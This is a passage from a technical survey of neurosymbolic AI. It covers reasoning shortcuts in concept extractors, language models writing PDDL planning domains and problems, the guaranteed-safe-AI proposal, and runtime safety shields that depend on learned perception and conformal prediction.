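Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, tested whether this kind of analysis predicts what trained networks do. In experiments with handwritten arithmetic, all 94 observed shortcuts occurred at a product of 0, the one answer where the theory allowed them, and none at the 48 answers where it ruled them out. If one digit is 0, the product is 0 whatever the other digit is, so the label gives no information about the other digit. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of 0, every shortcut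 occurred at the answer 7 instead.

Twelve other answers were ambiguous under a broader version of the theory but produced no shortcuts, so a possible shortcut may never occur in practice. Xu also corrected the earlier framework's definition of symmetry, which assumes that all concepts take values from the same list. This is false for benchmarks that mix colours, shapes and sizes. Padding the lists to equal length, an obvious workaround, left 91% of the pairs of solutions in one benchmark unexplained by symmetry, when the correct figure was 0%.

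### Measurements of labels and concepts

The 2023 paper by Marconato and colleagues compared DeepProbLog, semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks (which use fuzzy logic). The researchers first trained networks on data covering every combination of concepts, and examined 30 per system that had learned the labels almost perfectly. On the three-bit task, all of these networks had learned shortcuts. On digit addition, 97% had done so with DeepProbLog, 83% with semantic loss and 100% with Logic Tensor Networks. When the networks had to extract each concept separately, none learned shortcuts on either task.

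Separate extraction was not enough when the data were incomplete. In a second version of digit addition, the training set contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, all of them two even digits or two odd digits. Both kinds of pair have an even sum, so a network can swap the meanings of odd and even digits. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms. It also includes BDD-OIA, a set of real driving scenes with 21 concepts and four possible actions.

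| Task | System | Label F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even and odd sums | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Even and odd sums | Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Even and odd sums | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Driving scenes | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Driving scenes | DeepProbLog with concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |

On the sums, the networks misclassified almost every digit but got most or nearly all of the labels right. Random guessing would have identified about one digit in ten. Testing a system on more sums of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

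The driving result is harder to interpret. An extractor trained directly on the concept labels scored only 60.3, so causes other than shortcuts, such as difficult images or poor annotations, must account for much of the shortfall from 100. The researchers found, for example, that annotators had often marked the concepts needed for a left turn as absent when they were present. The best evidence of shortcuts is the gap of about 21 points between DeepProbLog trained only on actions and the versions trained on concepts. Adding concept labels also lowered the action score from 71.4 to 68.2, so developers who chose a system by its action score would pick the one with the worse concepts.

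Developers need some concept labels to measure concept accuracy directly. Without them, they can train several networks and compare the concepts the networks predict. If the networks all predict the task labels correctly but disagree on the concepts, at least one has learned a shortcut. Agreement is weaker evidence that the concepts are right, because the networks may all have learned the same shortcut.

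### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Cost | Proven effect | Result in the 2023 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | People annotate concepts | Only the intended map remains if the labels cover every concept in every combination | Driving concept F1 rose from 39.4 to 60.5 |
| Several tasks at once | Labels for every task | Only maps that fit all the tasks remain | Concept F1 of at least 98 with sums and products, against 0 with sums alone |
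| Reconstruction | A second network that redraws the image | Removes maps that merge concepts, but not maps that swap them | No improvement on even and odd sums when used alone |
| Separate extraction | A way to divide the input | Greatly reduces the number of possible maps | No shortcuts on complete data, but many on incomplete data |

Concept labels are the most direct remedy. Labeling every combination of concepts is rarely practical, since 20 yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations. A flexible network can also fit the labeled combinations and still get the concepts wrong in the rest. On the even and odd sums, adding concept labels alone left DeepProbLog's concept F1 at 0.1. Adding both the labels and a penalty that encouraged the network to use all the digits equally often raised it to 88.0. The labels and penalty together brought Logic Tensor Networks to 98.6 but semantic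 loss only to 41.5, so a remedy that works for one system may not work for another.

Prototypes need fewer annotations because the developer labels only a few examples of each concept. The network then classifies new inputs by their similarity to these examples. The survey reports a proof that this method can remove as many shortcuts as full concept labels if the concepts form separate clusters in the network's internal representation. In published tests, the method prevented shortcuts on several artificial tasks but not on BDD-OIA.

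Training on several tasks can take less work if labels for a second task already exist, but finding a task that separates the right concepts is difficult. Adding the emergency rule to the driving task would reduce the 27 maps to 4, and the remaining errors would affect neither task. A rule about bicycles, however, would not reduce the confusion between pedestrians and red lights.

Reconstruction requires no labels, because a network that labels both 2 and 5 as 4 has an output that doesn't show which digit to redraw. But a street scene is much harder to redraw than a digit, and in the two-sum example reconstruction left 36 of the 60 readings. Separate extraction also works best on simple inputs. Addition tasks come with one digit per image, whereas a street scene needs another tool to find the objects, and that tool can make mistakes.

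Developers can sometimes fix the meanings after training by checking the network's symbols against a few labelled images and renaming the symbols to match. This works if the network has swapped two concepts, but not if it has merged them, because renaming a symbol that stands for both pedestrians and red lights doesn't separate the two.

Work from 2026 has produced modest gains. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, encode rules and constraints together in a single matrix and conclude that how a system connects its rules to the network strongly affects shortcuts. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) instead gives the network prior knowledge about which concepts are likely to occur together. On a version of BDD-OIA, this consistently improved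 concept F1, by about 1 to 5 points out of 100. The largest improvement, on an addition task, came from telling the network the order of the digits, which cannot be inferred from the sum. Without that information, the gains shrank.

There are more shortcuts when the system also has to learn the rules, because it can combine wrong concepts with wrong rules and still predict every label correctly. According to the survey, concept labels can make such a system's concepts accurate without ensuring that it learns the correct rules.

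### Expressing uncertainty

When no practical remedy removes a shortcut, the system can at least report which concepts are uncertain. Ordinary extractors tend to give high confidence even to concepts that the labels leave undetermined. One reason is the independence assumption, which many systems use to make inference faster. The extractor gives each concept its own probability and multiplies these to get the probability of a combination.

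Suppose an image shows a pedestrian and no red light. The labels do not determine which symbol to use, so a cautious extractor would give "red light only" and "pedestrian only" a probability of 50% each. An extractor with independent outputs cannot do this. If it gives each symbol a probability of 0.5, it also gives "neither" a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the car fails to stop a quarter of the time. Training penalises this, and the extractor can make stopping certain only by being certain of at least one symbol, even though the labels give no basis for choosing which one. The survey cites a 2025 proof by van Krieken and colleagues that, for most kinds of rules, the independence assumption prevents a system from representing its uncertainty about shortcuts.

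The independence assumption is different from separate extraction. Separate extraction removes shortcuts by restricting which part of the image each output can depend on. The independence assumption restricts only how the probabilities combine, so each output may still depend on the whole image, and a pedestrian can still trigger `red light`.

A method called bears avoids the assumption by training several extractors and encouraging them to learn different shortcuts. If half report only a red light and half report only a pedestrian, their average gives each of those combinations 50% and "neither" 0%. The car still stops, but the disagreement shows that neither symbol is trustworthy. In experiments described in the survey, 5 to 10 extractors were enough. NeSyDM achieves similar or better results with a single diffusion model, which fills in the concepts step by step so that later ones can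 depend on earlier ones.

These methods help people decide what to label. An annotator who labels the most uncertain concepts first can remove shortcuts with fewer labels. The methods do not correct the concepts.

Marra and colleagues object to treating independence as a general weakness of neurosymbolic AI. They call it a modelling choice and list several systems in which concepts can depend directly on one another. Even DeepProbLog, whose basic random facts are independent, can express dependence through its rules. For example, a program could include a hidden fact with a probability of 0.5 and derive "pedestrian" when it is true and "red light" when it is false, so that the two symbols are never both absent.

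Marra and colleagues accept that van Krieken and colleagues' results apply wherever a developer imposes independence, so the two groups disagree mainly about how far the results extend. Without the independence assumption, a system can express doubt about a concept, but it still lacks information about what the concept means. Marra and colleagues give an example in which the only requirement is that the digits in two images add up to the digit in a third. A network can satisfy this requirement by reading every image as 0.

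### Foundation models as concept extractors

Developers can also prompt a foundation model, a large model already trained on broad data, instead of training an extractor. Such a model has learned words like "pedestrian" from many contexts, which resembles having both concept labels and many tasks. Because it isn't trained on the new task's final labels, its concepts aren't distorted to fit them.

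*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) compared prompted models with extractors trained through two neurosymbolic systems, Scallop and ISED. The best of the trained systems beat the best prompted model by 11 percentage points on sums of five digits, 25 on handwritten formulas and 31 on identifying plants from their leaves. The best prompted model led by 39 points on family relationships described in text and by 15 on questions about images of simple objects.

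The researchers then examined problems that Scallop had solved and Google's Gemini had not. Scallop's intermediate symbols were correct in none of these cases for family relationships, 14% for simple objects and, according to human judges, 16% for leaves. If Scallop had succeeded by perceiving the inputs better, these symbols should have been correct. In one family problem, it reached the right answer from an invented fact, that Benjamin was Timothy's son.

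About 60% of the judges' responses disagreed with Scallop on the shape and edge of a leaf, but this evidence is weaker than it appears because the judges often disagreed with each other too, and they hardly agreed at all on texture. Some errors also came from incomplete rules rather than the shortcuts discussed above. With these rules, correct symbols would have led to a wrong answer or none, and training rewarded incorrect symbols.

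Prompted models also lost less accuracy when images were slightly noisy. On handwritten formulas, noise lowered accuracy by 21 points for the trained system and 6 for the prompted one. These tests used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones, so current models may have closed some of the remaining gaps.

Foundation models still make perceptual mistakes. The survey cites 2025 studies in which they failed to identify some basic visual concepts, and warns that using them to produce concept labels can add a lot of noise to training. Marra and colleagues add that an extractor built this way may inherit the model's misunderstandings of a concept. Researchers do not yet know whether foundation models learn reasoning shortcuts, because the existing theory covers systems with fixed rules and a separate extractor. That theory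 would apply if a developer fine-tuned a foundation model through fixed rules using only the final labels.

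## Planning with symbolic models of the world

Even a concept extractor that makes no mistakes describes only the current state. To choose what to do next, a system also needs rules for how actions change that state. A classical planner takes these rules from a domain model and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal.

### What a valid plan guarantees

Most planners take input in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A domain file defines the types of object, the predicates (such as "at") and the actions. A problem file adds the particular objects, the initial state and the goal.

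A state is the set of facts that are true, and any fact missing from the set counts as false. Each action a has preconditions Pre(a), facts that it adds, Add(a), and facts that it deletes, Del(a):

- The action can run in state s if Pre(a) ⊆ s.
- It then produces the state s′ = (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a).

A plan is valid if each action can run when it is reached and the final state satisfies the goal. Checking this takes a single pass through the plan. The validator in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) parses each action, compares its preconditions with the current state, and then checks whether the final state satisfies the goal.

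Finding a plan is much harder. Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) note in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* that some versions of PDDL are expressive enough to make planning undecidable. When the number of states is finite, though, an exhaustive search is sound and complete.

Classical planning also assumes that actions have predictable effects, that nothing else changes the world and that the planner knows the whole initial state. A valid plan is certain to work in the world only if these assumptions hold and the domain's rules are right.

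### A loading action with a missing precondition

Chen and colleagues illustrate PDDL with a delivery domain in which a vehicle can pick up a package only if both are at the same location. Suppose a language model writes a simpler version and forgets that the truck has to be there:

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive from A to B | Truck at A | Truck at B | Truck at A |
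| Load at A | Package at A | Package in truck | Package at A |
| Unload at A | Truck at A; package in truck | Package at A | Package in truck |

The truck is at the depot, the package is at the office, and the goal is to have the package at the depot. The correct plan has four steps: drive to the office, load, drive back, unload. The planner instead returns two:

1. Load at the office. The package is at the office, so the action can run. The new state is "truck at depot, package in truck".
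2. Unload at the depot. Both preconditions hold, and the new state is "truck at depot, package at depot".

The plan is valid in this domain because it reaches the goal, so a validator that reads the same domain file will accept it. In the real world, the first step fails because the truck is several streets away from the package. A validator with the correct domain would reject the plan at that step.

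A planner that looks for the shortest plan will always choose these two steps over the correct four, so optimising a plan can favour one that relies on omissions in the domain. An unnecessary precondition tends to be easier to notice than a missing one. If loading required a forklift and no location had one, the planner would find no plan and someone would investigate. Missing conditions also tend to be harder to notice than unnecessary ones in program specifications.

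### When a language model writes the goal or the problem

The language model has the least to do when it writes only the goal, while people supply the domain and software supplies the initial state. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, collected 90 goals from employees of their company, most of whom had no experience of PDDL. Six models from 2025 handled 92% to 96% of them correctly, and only one response in the experiment had invalid syntax.

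Half of the goals, 45 in all, could not be expressed in the domain provided, and the right answer was to say so. Each model instead wrote a formal goal for two to four of them, which would lead a planner to pursue a goal that nobody had asked for. The models made this error much more often with an earlier prompt, before the researchers added examples of why a goal might be inexpressible.

In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a correct domain and asked it to write the whole problem, including the objects and the initial state. Their system accepts a problem if it parses, fits the domain and has a plan that the validator VAL confirms, and if a language model acting as critic finds no mismatch with the English description.

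With one worked example in the prompt, 58.3% of GPT-4.1-mini's problems on the Planetarium benchmark passed all these checks, but only 41.7% were equivalent to the reference. For domains with durations or numerical quantities, 73.3% passed and 6.7% matched the reference. Additional runs with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed the same pattern. *Planetarium* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, reported a wider gap for GPT-4o: 94.4% of its problems seemed valid and 24.8% were correct.

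Rosa and colleagues caution that a mismatch does not prove an error, because a task can have several correct encodings. This matters most for the 6.7% figure, which comes from a strict comparison of the files' contents. The critic's acceptance is also weak evidence that a problem is faithful. When the researchers checked 24 outputs by hand, the critic agreed with them on only 13. It had accepted three unfaithful problems and rejected eight faithful ones.

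Repairing problems to satisfy such a critic can make them worse. On 60 problems from three other domains, repair raised the acceptance rate from 40.0% to 41.7% but lowered the share that matched the reference from 66.7% to 56.7%.

### When it writes the domain

*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that write both files. The agent receives an English description and the names of the actions and their parameters, and must work out the preconditions and effects. A planner then solves the generated problem, and a simulator with the true rules executes the plan. The table shows how many of 106 problems passed each stage with each language model.

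| Language model | Valid syntax | Planner found a plan | Plan worked in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 106 | 104 | 95 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98 | 96 | 65 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80 | 77 | 56 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 61 | 60 | 11 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 40 | 23 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7 | 4 | 0 |

For the first four models, almost every file with valid syntax was also solvable, so solvability was a poor indicator of whether a plan would work. When the planner found a plan, it worked 91% of the time with DeepSeek's domains and 18% with Qwen's. A few failures may have come from the step where a language model converts the plan to the simulator's format. In a test on correct plans, 98.1% still worked after this conversion.

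Many of the faulty domains resembled the truck example. In a task about moving rings between pegs, models often left out the rule that a robot can't take a ring from underneath another one. PDDLCoder includes a second agent that looks for such mistakes by comparing the plan with the English description, without access to the PDDL. Removing this agent raised the number of plans that failed in the simulator from 9 to 28.

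Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SPAR*, generated planning domains for drones and corrected the syntax, by hand where necessary. Using domains from their best method, a planner solved 95.19% of 270 problems. They warn that the plans may still be infeasible, so they also executed plans from the generated domains under the true rules, and plans from the true domains under the generated rules. The second test succeeded more often throughout. Missing preconditions would produce this result, because a domain that permits too much accepts every correct plan along with many wrong ones.

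High solving rates can therefore be misleading. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports that planners solved 95% of test problems with domains written by DeepSeek v4 Flash and 93% with domains written by GPT-5-mini. A problem counted as solved if a planner found a plan in the generated domain, so the truck domain would have passed. The system also stops refining a domain as soon as any planner solves a single practice problem.

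Liu and colleagues also found that the domains contained, on average, 97% to 99% of the true preconditions and effects. This measure ignores any wrong ones that the model added. In the Movie domain, both models left out 15% of the true effects, but planners still solved every problem.

### Three ways to divide the work

| Division of labour | What people must trust | What the system guarantees | How it fails |
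|---|---|---|---|
| The language model writes the domain and a planner solves it | The generated domain and problem | The plan reaches the goal in that domain | The plan breaks a rule that the model left out |
| The language model proposes plans and a validator checks them | An existing domain and problem | Every accepted plan is valid in that domain | The model may never propose a valid plan |
| Constraints on decoding block actions whose preconditions don't hold | The encoded preconditions and the initial state | Every action satisfies its encoded preconditions | The plan runs but misses the goal, or the constraints exclude good plans |

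Writing a planning domain first gives no advantage if the domain is poor. In Laule and colleagues' tests with DeepSeek v4 Flash, PDDLCoder solved 89.6% of the problems, but two earlier domain-writing methods solved 45.3% and 34.9%. Two methods that asked the model for a plan directly solved 74.5% and 69.8%. The simpler of the two direct methods failed on every problem with more than 100 objects, whereas PDDLCoder solved the largest problem in the test.

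At least about a quarter of the directly written plans were wrong. A validator with the true rules would have caught all of them, because it would run the same checks as the simulator. The second arrangement therefore gives the strongest guarantee of the three, but only if somebody already has the true rules. It uses the same proposer and checker design as before, with a domain file in place of a theorem.

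Chen and colleagues check actions during execution. A language model writes a program that chooses an action for any given state. If the preconditions of the chosen action don't hold, other code substitutes a random action whose preconditions are met. The system returns a plan only after reaching the goal, so any plan it returns is valid even if the program is bad, but a bad program may run forever without reaching the goal. Using the program to guide an exhaustive search restores completeness when the number of states is finite.

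*Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends constrained decoding from grammar to the preconditions of actions. One automaton (a machine with finitely many states) tracks the format of the text, and another tracks the objects after each complete action. If the dishwasher is closed, the second automaton blocks "put the plate in the dishwasher", and the model has to write "open the dishwasher" first. For a typical household task, a single automaton tracking both would need 107 terabytes of memory. Keeping them separate reduces this to 1.6 gigabytes.

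Meta-Ctrl also favours actions that leave more ways to finish the task. On 100 household tasks, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model alone reached no goals, and only 1% of its plans could run to the end. With Meta-Ctrl, every plan ran and 47% reached the goal. Controlling only the format can widen the gap between the share of plans that run and the share that succeed. In a test on VirtualHome, a simulator of household activities, 97.3% of plans ran but only 1.4% succeeded, because the model wrote short plans that did almost nothing.

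The results depended on how much the researchers could encode. The VirtualHome prompts contained enough information to derive 82% of the preconditions, and 90.4% of plans succeeded. The prompts for BEHAVIOR, another household benchmark, covered only 24%, so the researchers added information from a public catalogue of objects and some general rules. On BEHAVIOR, 89% of plans ran but only 34% succeeded. Some of the added rules were too strict and excluded 17% of the benchmark's correct plans. When the constraints leave no possible plan, Meta-Ctrl checks only the format, so the preconditions are no longer guaranteed.

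In the same paper, Yidou-Weng and colleagues gave Fast Downward, a widely used conventional planner, the benchmark's complete PDDL domain. It solved nearly every problem, but only 47.2% of its plans succeeded in VirtualHome and 13% in BEHAVIOR. The domain and its goal language did not fully match the simulators, so plans that were provably correct under the domain's rules failed, even though no language model had written them.

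In tests on a real robot arm, all 60 of Meta-Ctrl's plans met their encoded preconditions and goals, but the robot completed 51 of the tasks. Four attempts failed during perception and five failed while the arm was moving. The guarantee holds for the robot's estimate of its state, so it also depends on the cameras.

### Building symbols from skills

In all of these systems, a person or a language model decides which facts the domain can represent. *From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) instead derives the symbols a robot needs from the robot's skills.

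A skill, such as picking up a key, has an initiation set I, which contains every detailed physical state from which the robot can carry it out. A symbol is a name for a set of such states, together with a test for membership. Suppose the robot starts somewhere in a set Z and plans to use skill o₁ and then o₂. It can definitely do so if and only if:

- Z ⊆ I₁, so o₁ can run from every possible starting state.
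- Im(Z, o₁) ⊆ I₂, where the image Im(Z, o₁) is the set of all states that o₁ might lead to from Z.

A longer plan requires the second test again for each additional skill. Konidaris and colleagues prove that a representation is sufficient for planning if it can express every initiation set and compute every image. Both abilities are also necessary, because any other correct test must express the same conditions.

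For the truck, the initiation set of "load" contains only states in which the truck is beside the package. A symbol for that set includes this precondition even if nobody thought to write it down.

The images can be arbitrarily complicated, which makes them hard to compute. The computation is manageable if a skill leads to the same set of end states wherever it starts. A weaker condition is enough, namely that treating the end states as the same never changes whether the next skill can run. The robot can then draw an arrow from one skill to another whenever all the end states of the first are in the initiation set of the second, and plan by searching for a path along the arrows.

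"Walk through the door you are facing" breaks this condition because the robot may end up in different rooms. Defining a separate skill for each door solves the problem. Most skills leave part of the world unchanged, so a more general condition applies only to the variables that a skill changes. Driving an empty truck changes the truck's position, while driving a loaded one also moves the packages, so these would have to be two skills as well.

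The proof requires the exact sets, but a robot can test only whether a skill will run in its current state and has to learn the rest from experience. If it wrongly learns that loading works when the truck is down the road, the planner can again produce the faulty plan. The theorem also covers only plans that are certain to succeed, although the second half of the paper extends the approach to probabilities of success.

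*SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) combines this approach with a foundation model. The robot tries its skills and looks for pairs of attempts, one successful and one failed, that its current rules cannot distinguish. It then prompts the foundation model for a predicate that distinguishes them. For example, if loading a package worked with the truck at the office and failed with the truck at the depot, a suitable predicate would be "the truck is at the package's location". The system keeps the new predicate only if it helps explain the attempts as a whole.

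Once the system has resolved all such pairs, its rules provably agree with every attempt so far about when each skill succeeds. The average error also provably approaches zero as the robot gathers more experience, provided that actions have predictable effects, the possible rules form a fixed finite collection, and the foundation model judges every predicate correctly from the images. Because of the last assumption, this second guarantee depends on the foundation model to solve the grounding problem.

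In a simulated kitchen, SkillWrapper solved 74% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones, compared with 81% and 58% for rules written by an expert. It also correctly returned no plan for every impossible problem, but this is easy for a system that rarely finds plans. A version that explored at random solved 4% of the easy problems and none of the hard ones, and it also returned no plan for every impossible problem.

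### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed using a similar argument for powerful AI systems in general. Their paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, calls for a world model that predicts how the AI system's actions would affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. Where certainty is impossible, the proof may instead show that the probability of harm is below some limit.

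The world model corresponds to the environment model E in ordinary verification, but it would have to cover far more. The paper ranks world models by how much assurance they offer. Black-box simulators learned from data rank near the bottom. Models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to agree with the laws of physics rank higher still.

The main objection is that nobody can validate such a model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay from the same year, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. He also argued that the most worrying threats involve systems such as human bodies and societies, which we can't model accurately and whose current state we don't have enough data about. One line missing from the truck model was enough to make a valid plan fail, and a model of a city's water supply would have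 many more lines to get wrong.

Supporters reply that a world model can be conservative instead of accurate. If engineers don't know when a truck's brakes might fail, the model can allow them to fail at any moment, and a proof of safety must then cover every case. Engineers then need to know less, but they still have to recognize that the brakes can fail. And if the model allows for too many possibilities, they can't prove that any useful action is safe. Sanjit Seshia, who co-wrote the proposal, had already foreseen this false-alarm problem for traffic.

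Another reply is to keep testing the model while the system runs. If observations differ from the model's predictions, a monitor can switch to a simpler controller that engineers trust. This would work well for the truck, because the failed loading step reveals the error without doing harm, but it would not help if the first sign of an error were an accident.

Supporters also point out that reviewers can inspect an explicit model. A reviewer can find and correct a missing precondition, whereas an error in what a neural network has learned about trucks may be spread across millions of parameters. This is a good reason to prefer explicit models, but reviewers may still miss mistakes that matter.

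Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency took up the idea with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed. It set out to develop tools for writing world models and checking proofs about them, with applications in limited areas such as energy networks. This restriction weakens the objection, because engineers already have tested models of many such systems.

Meta-Ctrl, a separate project, has similar components at the scale of a kitchen. An automaton models the objects, and a decoder enforces the encoded requirements. Its results on BEHAVIOR show that much depends on filling in the model, even in a simulated house.

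Yang and colleagues' experiments included impossible problems, which directly test whether a world model permits things that the world does not. On a real robot arm, the planner correctly found no plan for 67% of these problems when it used SkillWrapper's learned rules, and for 47% when it used an expert's rules. For the rest, it wrongly returned a plan. Some of these errors may have come from misread camera images rather than from the rules. The test environment contained five objects and had 34 possible states.

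## Runtime shields that rely on learned perception

A shield checks each action just before the machine carries it out, whereas a planner works out a whole sequence of actions in advance. The shield blocks any action that could violate a safety specification, so it needs information about the current state at every step. In a car or an aircraft, that information often comes from a neural network that interprets camera images.

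### Shields that know the state

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields for agents that learn by trial and error. Engineers supply a safety specification and a rough model of how the environment responds to actions. Software treats safety as a game in which the environment may do anything the model allows. It works backwards from violations of the specification to rule out every state from which the environment could force one, whatever the agent did. In each remaining state, the shield permits exactly the actions that are sure to lead to another remaining state.

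Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve adds 1 to 2 litres per second, and the outflow is between 0 and 1 litre per second. To limit wear, the valve must keep its position for at least three seconds after each change. The shield blocks the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres because, at 94 litres, three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would fill the tank. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres because, at 3 litres, three seconds without inflow could empty the tank. Within those limits, the agent can learn whatever timing uses the least energy.

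Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties:

- Correctness: whatever the agent proposes, the system never violates the specification, and at least one action is always available.
- Minimal interference: the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the action could lead to a violation that no later choice could rule out.

As with a proof checker, the argument doesn't depend on how the agent chooses, but it does depend on the model covering everything the environment can do and on the shield receiving the true water level. Suppose the tank holds 97 litres and a network reading the gauge reports 90. The shield lets the valve open, up to 6 litres flow in, and the tank can overflow.

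### Accepting a small risk

If any reading might be wrong, a shield that allows only actions certain to be safe will block almost everything, because hardly any action meets that standard. The alternative is to allow actions with a small probability of harm, which weakens the theorem even when the shield has the correct state.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can both keep the overall probability of harm within a limit and leave every safe policy alone. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Suppose a robot enters one of two rooms with equal probability, and in each room it can act safely or do something that always causes harm. The limit on harm is 50%. A policy that is reckless in only one room, whichever room that is, meets the limit, but a policy that is reckless in both always causes harm. The shield sees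 only the room the robot has entered, so to stop the policy that is reckless in both, it has to interfere with at least one of the two acceptable policies.

Small risks also accumulate over many steps. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) prove a bound for a shield that knows the state and blocks any action whose risk exceeds a fixed limit r. If the system starts in a safe state and always has a permitted action, its probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. With a limit of 1% and 20 steps, the bound is about 18%.

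### Conformal prediction and exchangeable data

Much of the research on shields with learned perception uses TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. The network uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading. Researchers usually divide the distance into five ranges and the heading into three, which gives 15 states.

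Scarbro and colleagues use conformal prediction to replace the network's single estimate with a set of possible states. Suppose engineers have 99 labelled images that the network did not train on. They measure the error in the network's position estimate for each image. If the 95th smallest error is 0.8 metres, the system reports each new position as the estimate plus or minus 0.8 metres.

This range contains the true position with a probability of at least 95% if the new image is exchangeable with the other 99, which means every ordering of the 100 images is equally probable. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. The argument works for any network, but an inaccurate one will have a wide range. The shield permits an action only if it is safe in every state within the range.

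*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) describes exchangeability informally as a distribution that stays the same across environments and over time. A new control policy can change the distribution even if the network, the camera and the weather stay the same. Suppose the set contains the true state for 99% of images taken near the centre line and 70% of those near the edge. If 95% of the calibration images come from near the line, overall coverage is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.70, or about 97.5%. If a new controller spends half its time near the edge, coverage falls to 84.5%.

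Adding a shield changes a system's policy. Scarbro and colleagues collected their images by placing a simulated robot at random positions on a taxiway, and they acknowledge that a shielded robot would visit different positions. They suggest collecting new data with the shield running, recalibrating and repeating, but leave it to later work to prove that this gives the desired guarantee.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2025) does prove a guarantee for a similar loop. In its example, a car predicts a pedestrian's path and keeps a safety radius around it. The car's behaviour affects the pedestrian's, so data from a slow car are not exchangeable with data from one that accelerates. The car starts with a radius large enough to be safe, such as 2 metres. After each round of driving, it recalculates the radius from the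 observed errors, plus a margin for the next policy change's effect on the pedestrian. If the data support 1.2 metres and the change can shift the pedestrian's path by at most 0.3 metres, the new radius is 1.5 metres.

The margin requires a proven limit on how strongly the pedestrian reacts to the car. Engineers can derive this limit for a simulated pedestrian but would have to assume it for a real one.

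Another repair gives more weight to calibration images that the new policy would encounter more often. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that these weights are hard to calculate for high-dimensional data, which would include camera images. Its method instead starts from a policy that already meets the safety requirement and limits how far the new policy can depart from it. Adaptive methods adjust the size of the set after each observed error, but according to *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), they generally give no probabilistic guarantee for control.

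### Bounding the error rate in each state

In the taxiway example, the new controller changed the mix of states but did not make the network any worse near the edge. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) therefore measures how often the network gives each report in each true state. Changing the controller does not change these rates, as long as the state captures everything that affects the network's errors.

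Labelled data can only estimate the rates, so the method puts an interval around each one. Suppose the network makes no errors on 300 labelled frames of one state. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the one-sided 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%.

The guarantee depends on all the intervals being right. With the failure state included, the TaxiNet model has 16 states and 16 possible reports, so there are 256 rates. The simplest way to be 95% confident in all of them is to divide the 5% risk of a wrong interval equally among the 256. The upper bound after 300 correct frames then rises to about 3% with the two-sided intervals that Scarbro and Mangal use.

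The shield uses the intervals to track beliefs. A belief gives each state a probability, based on all the actions and reports so far. Because each rate is known only to within an interval, many beliefs fit the same history. The shield permits an action only if its probability of being safe is at least a threshold β under every one of these beliefs.

For example, suppose an aircraft is equally likely to be left or right of the line, and steering right is safe only if it is on the left. In tests, the network confused the two in 8 of 100 frames from each side. It now reports "left". Using the 8% estimate, the belief that the aircraft is on the left is

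(0.5 × 0.92) / (0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.08) = 0.92.

If β is 0.9, a shield that uses only this estimate permits the turn. But the 95% interval for 8 errors in 100 frames runs from about 3.5% to 15%. If both error rates are 15%, the belief is only 0.85, so the interval shield blocks the turn.

More labelled frames can change the decision. With 80 errors in 1,000 frames, the estimated error rate is still 8%, but the upper bound is just under 10%, so the worst case narrowly passes. A second report of "left" from an aircraft that has not moved would also change the decision, because it would raise the worst case from 0.85 to about 0.97.

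Tracking every possible belief exactly soon becomes impractical because the number of extreme cases can multiply with each report. Scarbro and Mangal instead keep a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each state and update the bounds by linear programming. The bounds include every possible belief and some impossible ones, so the shield can block more actions than necessary, but it never permits an action that the exact calculation would block.

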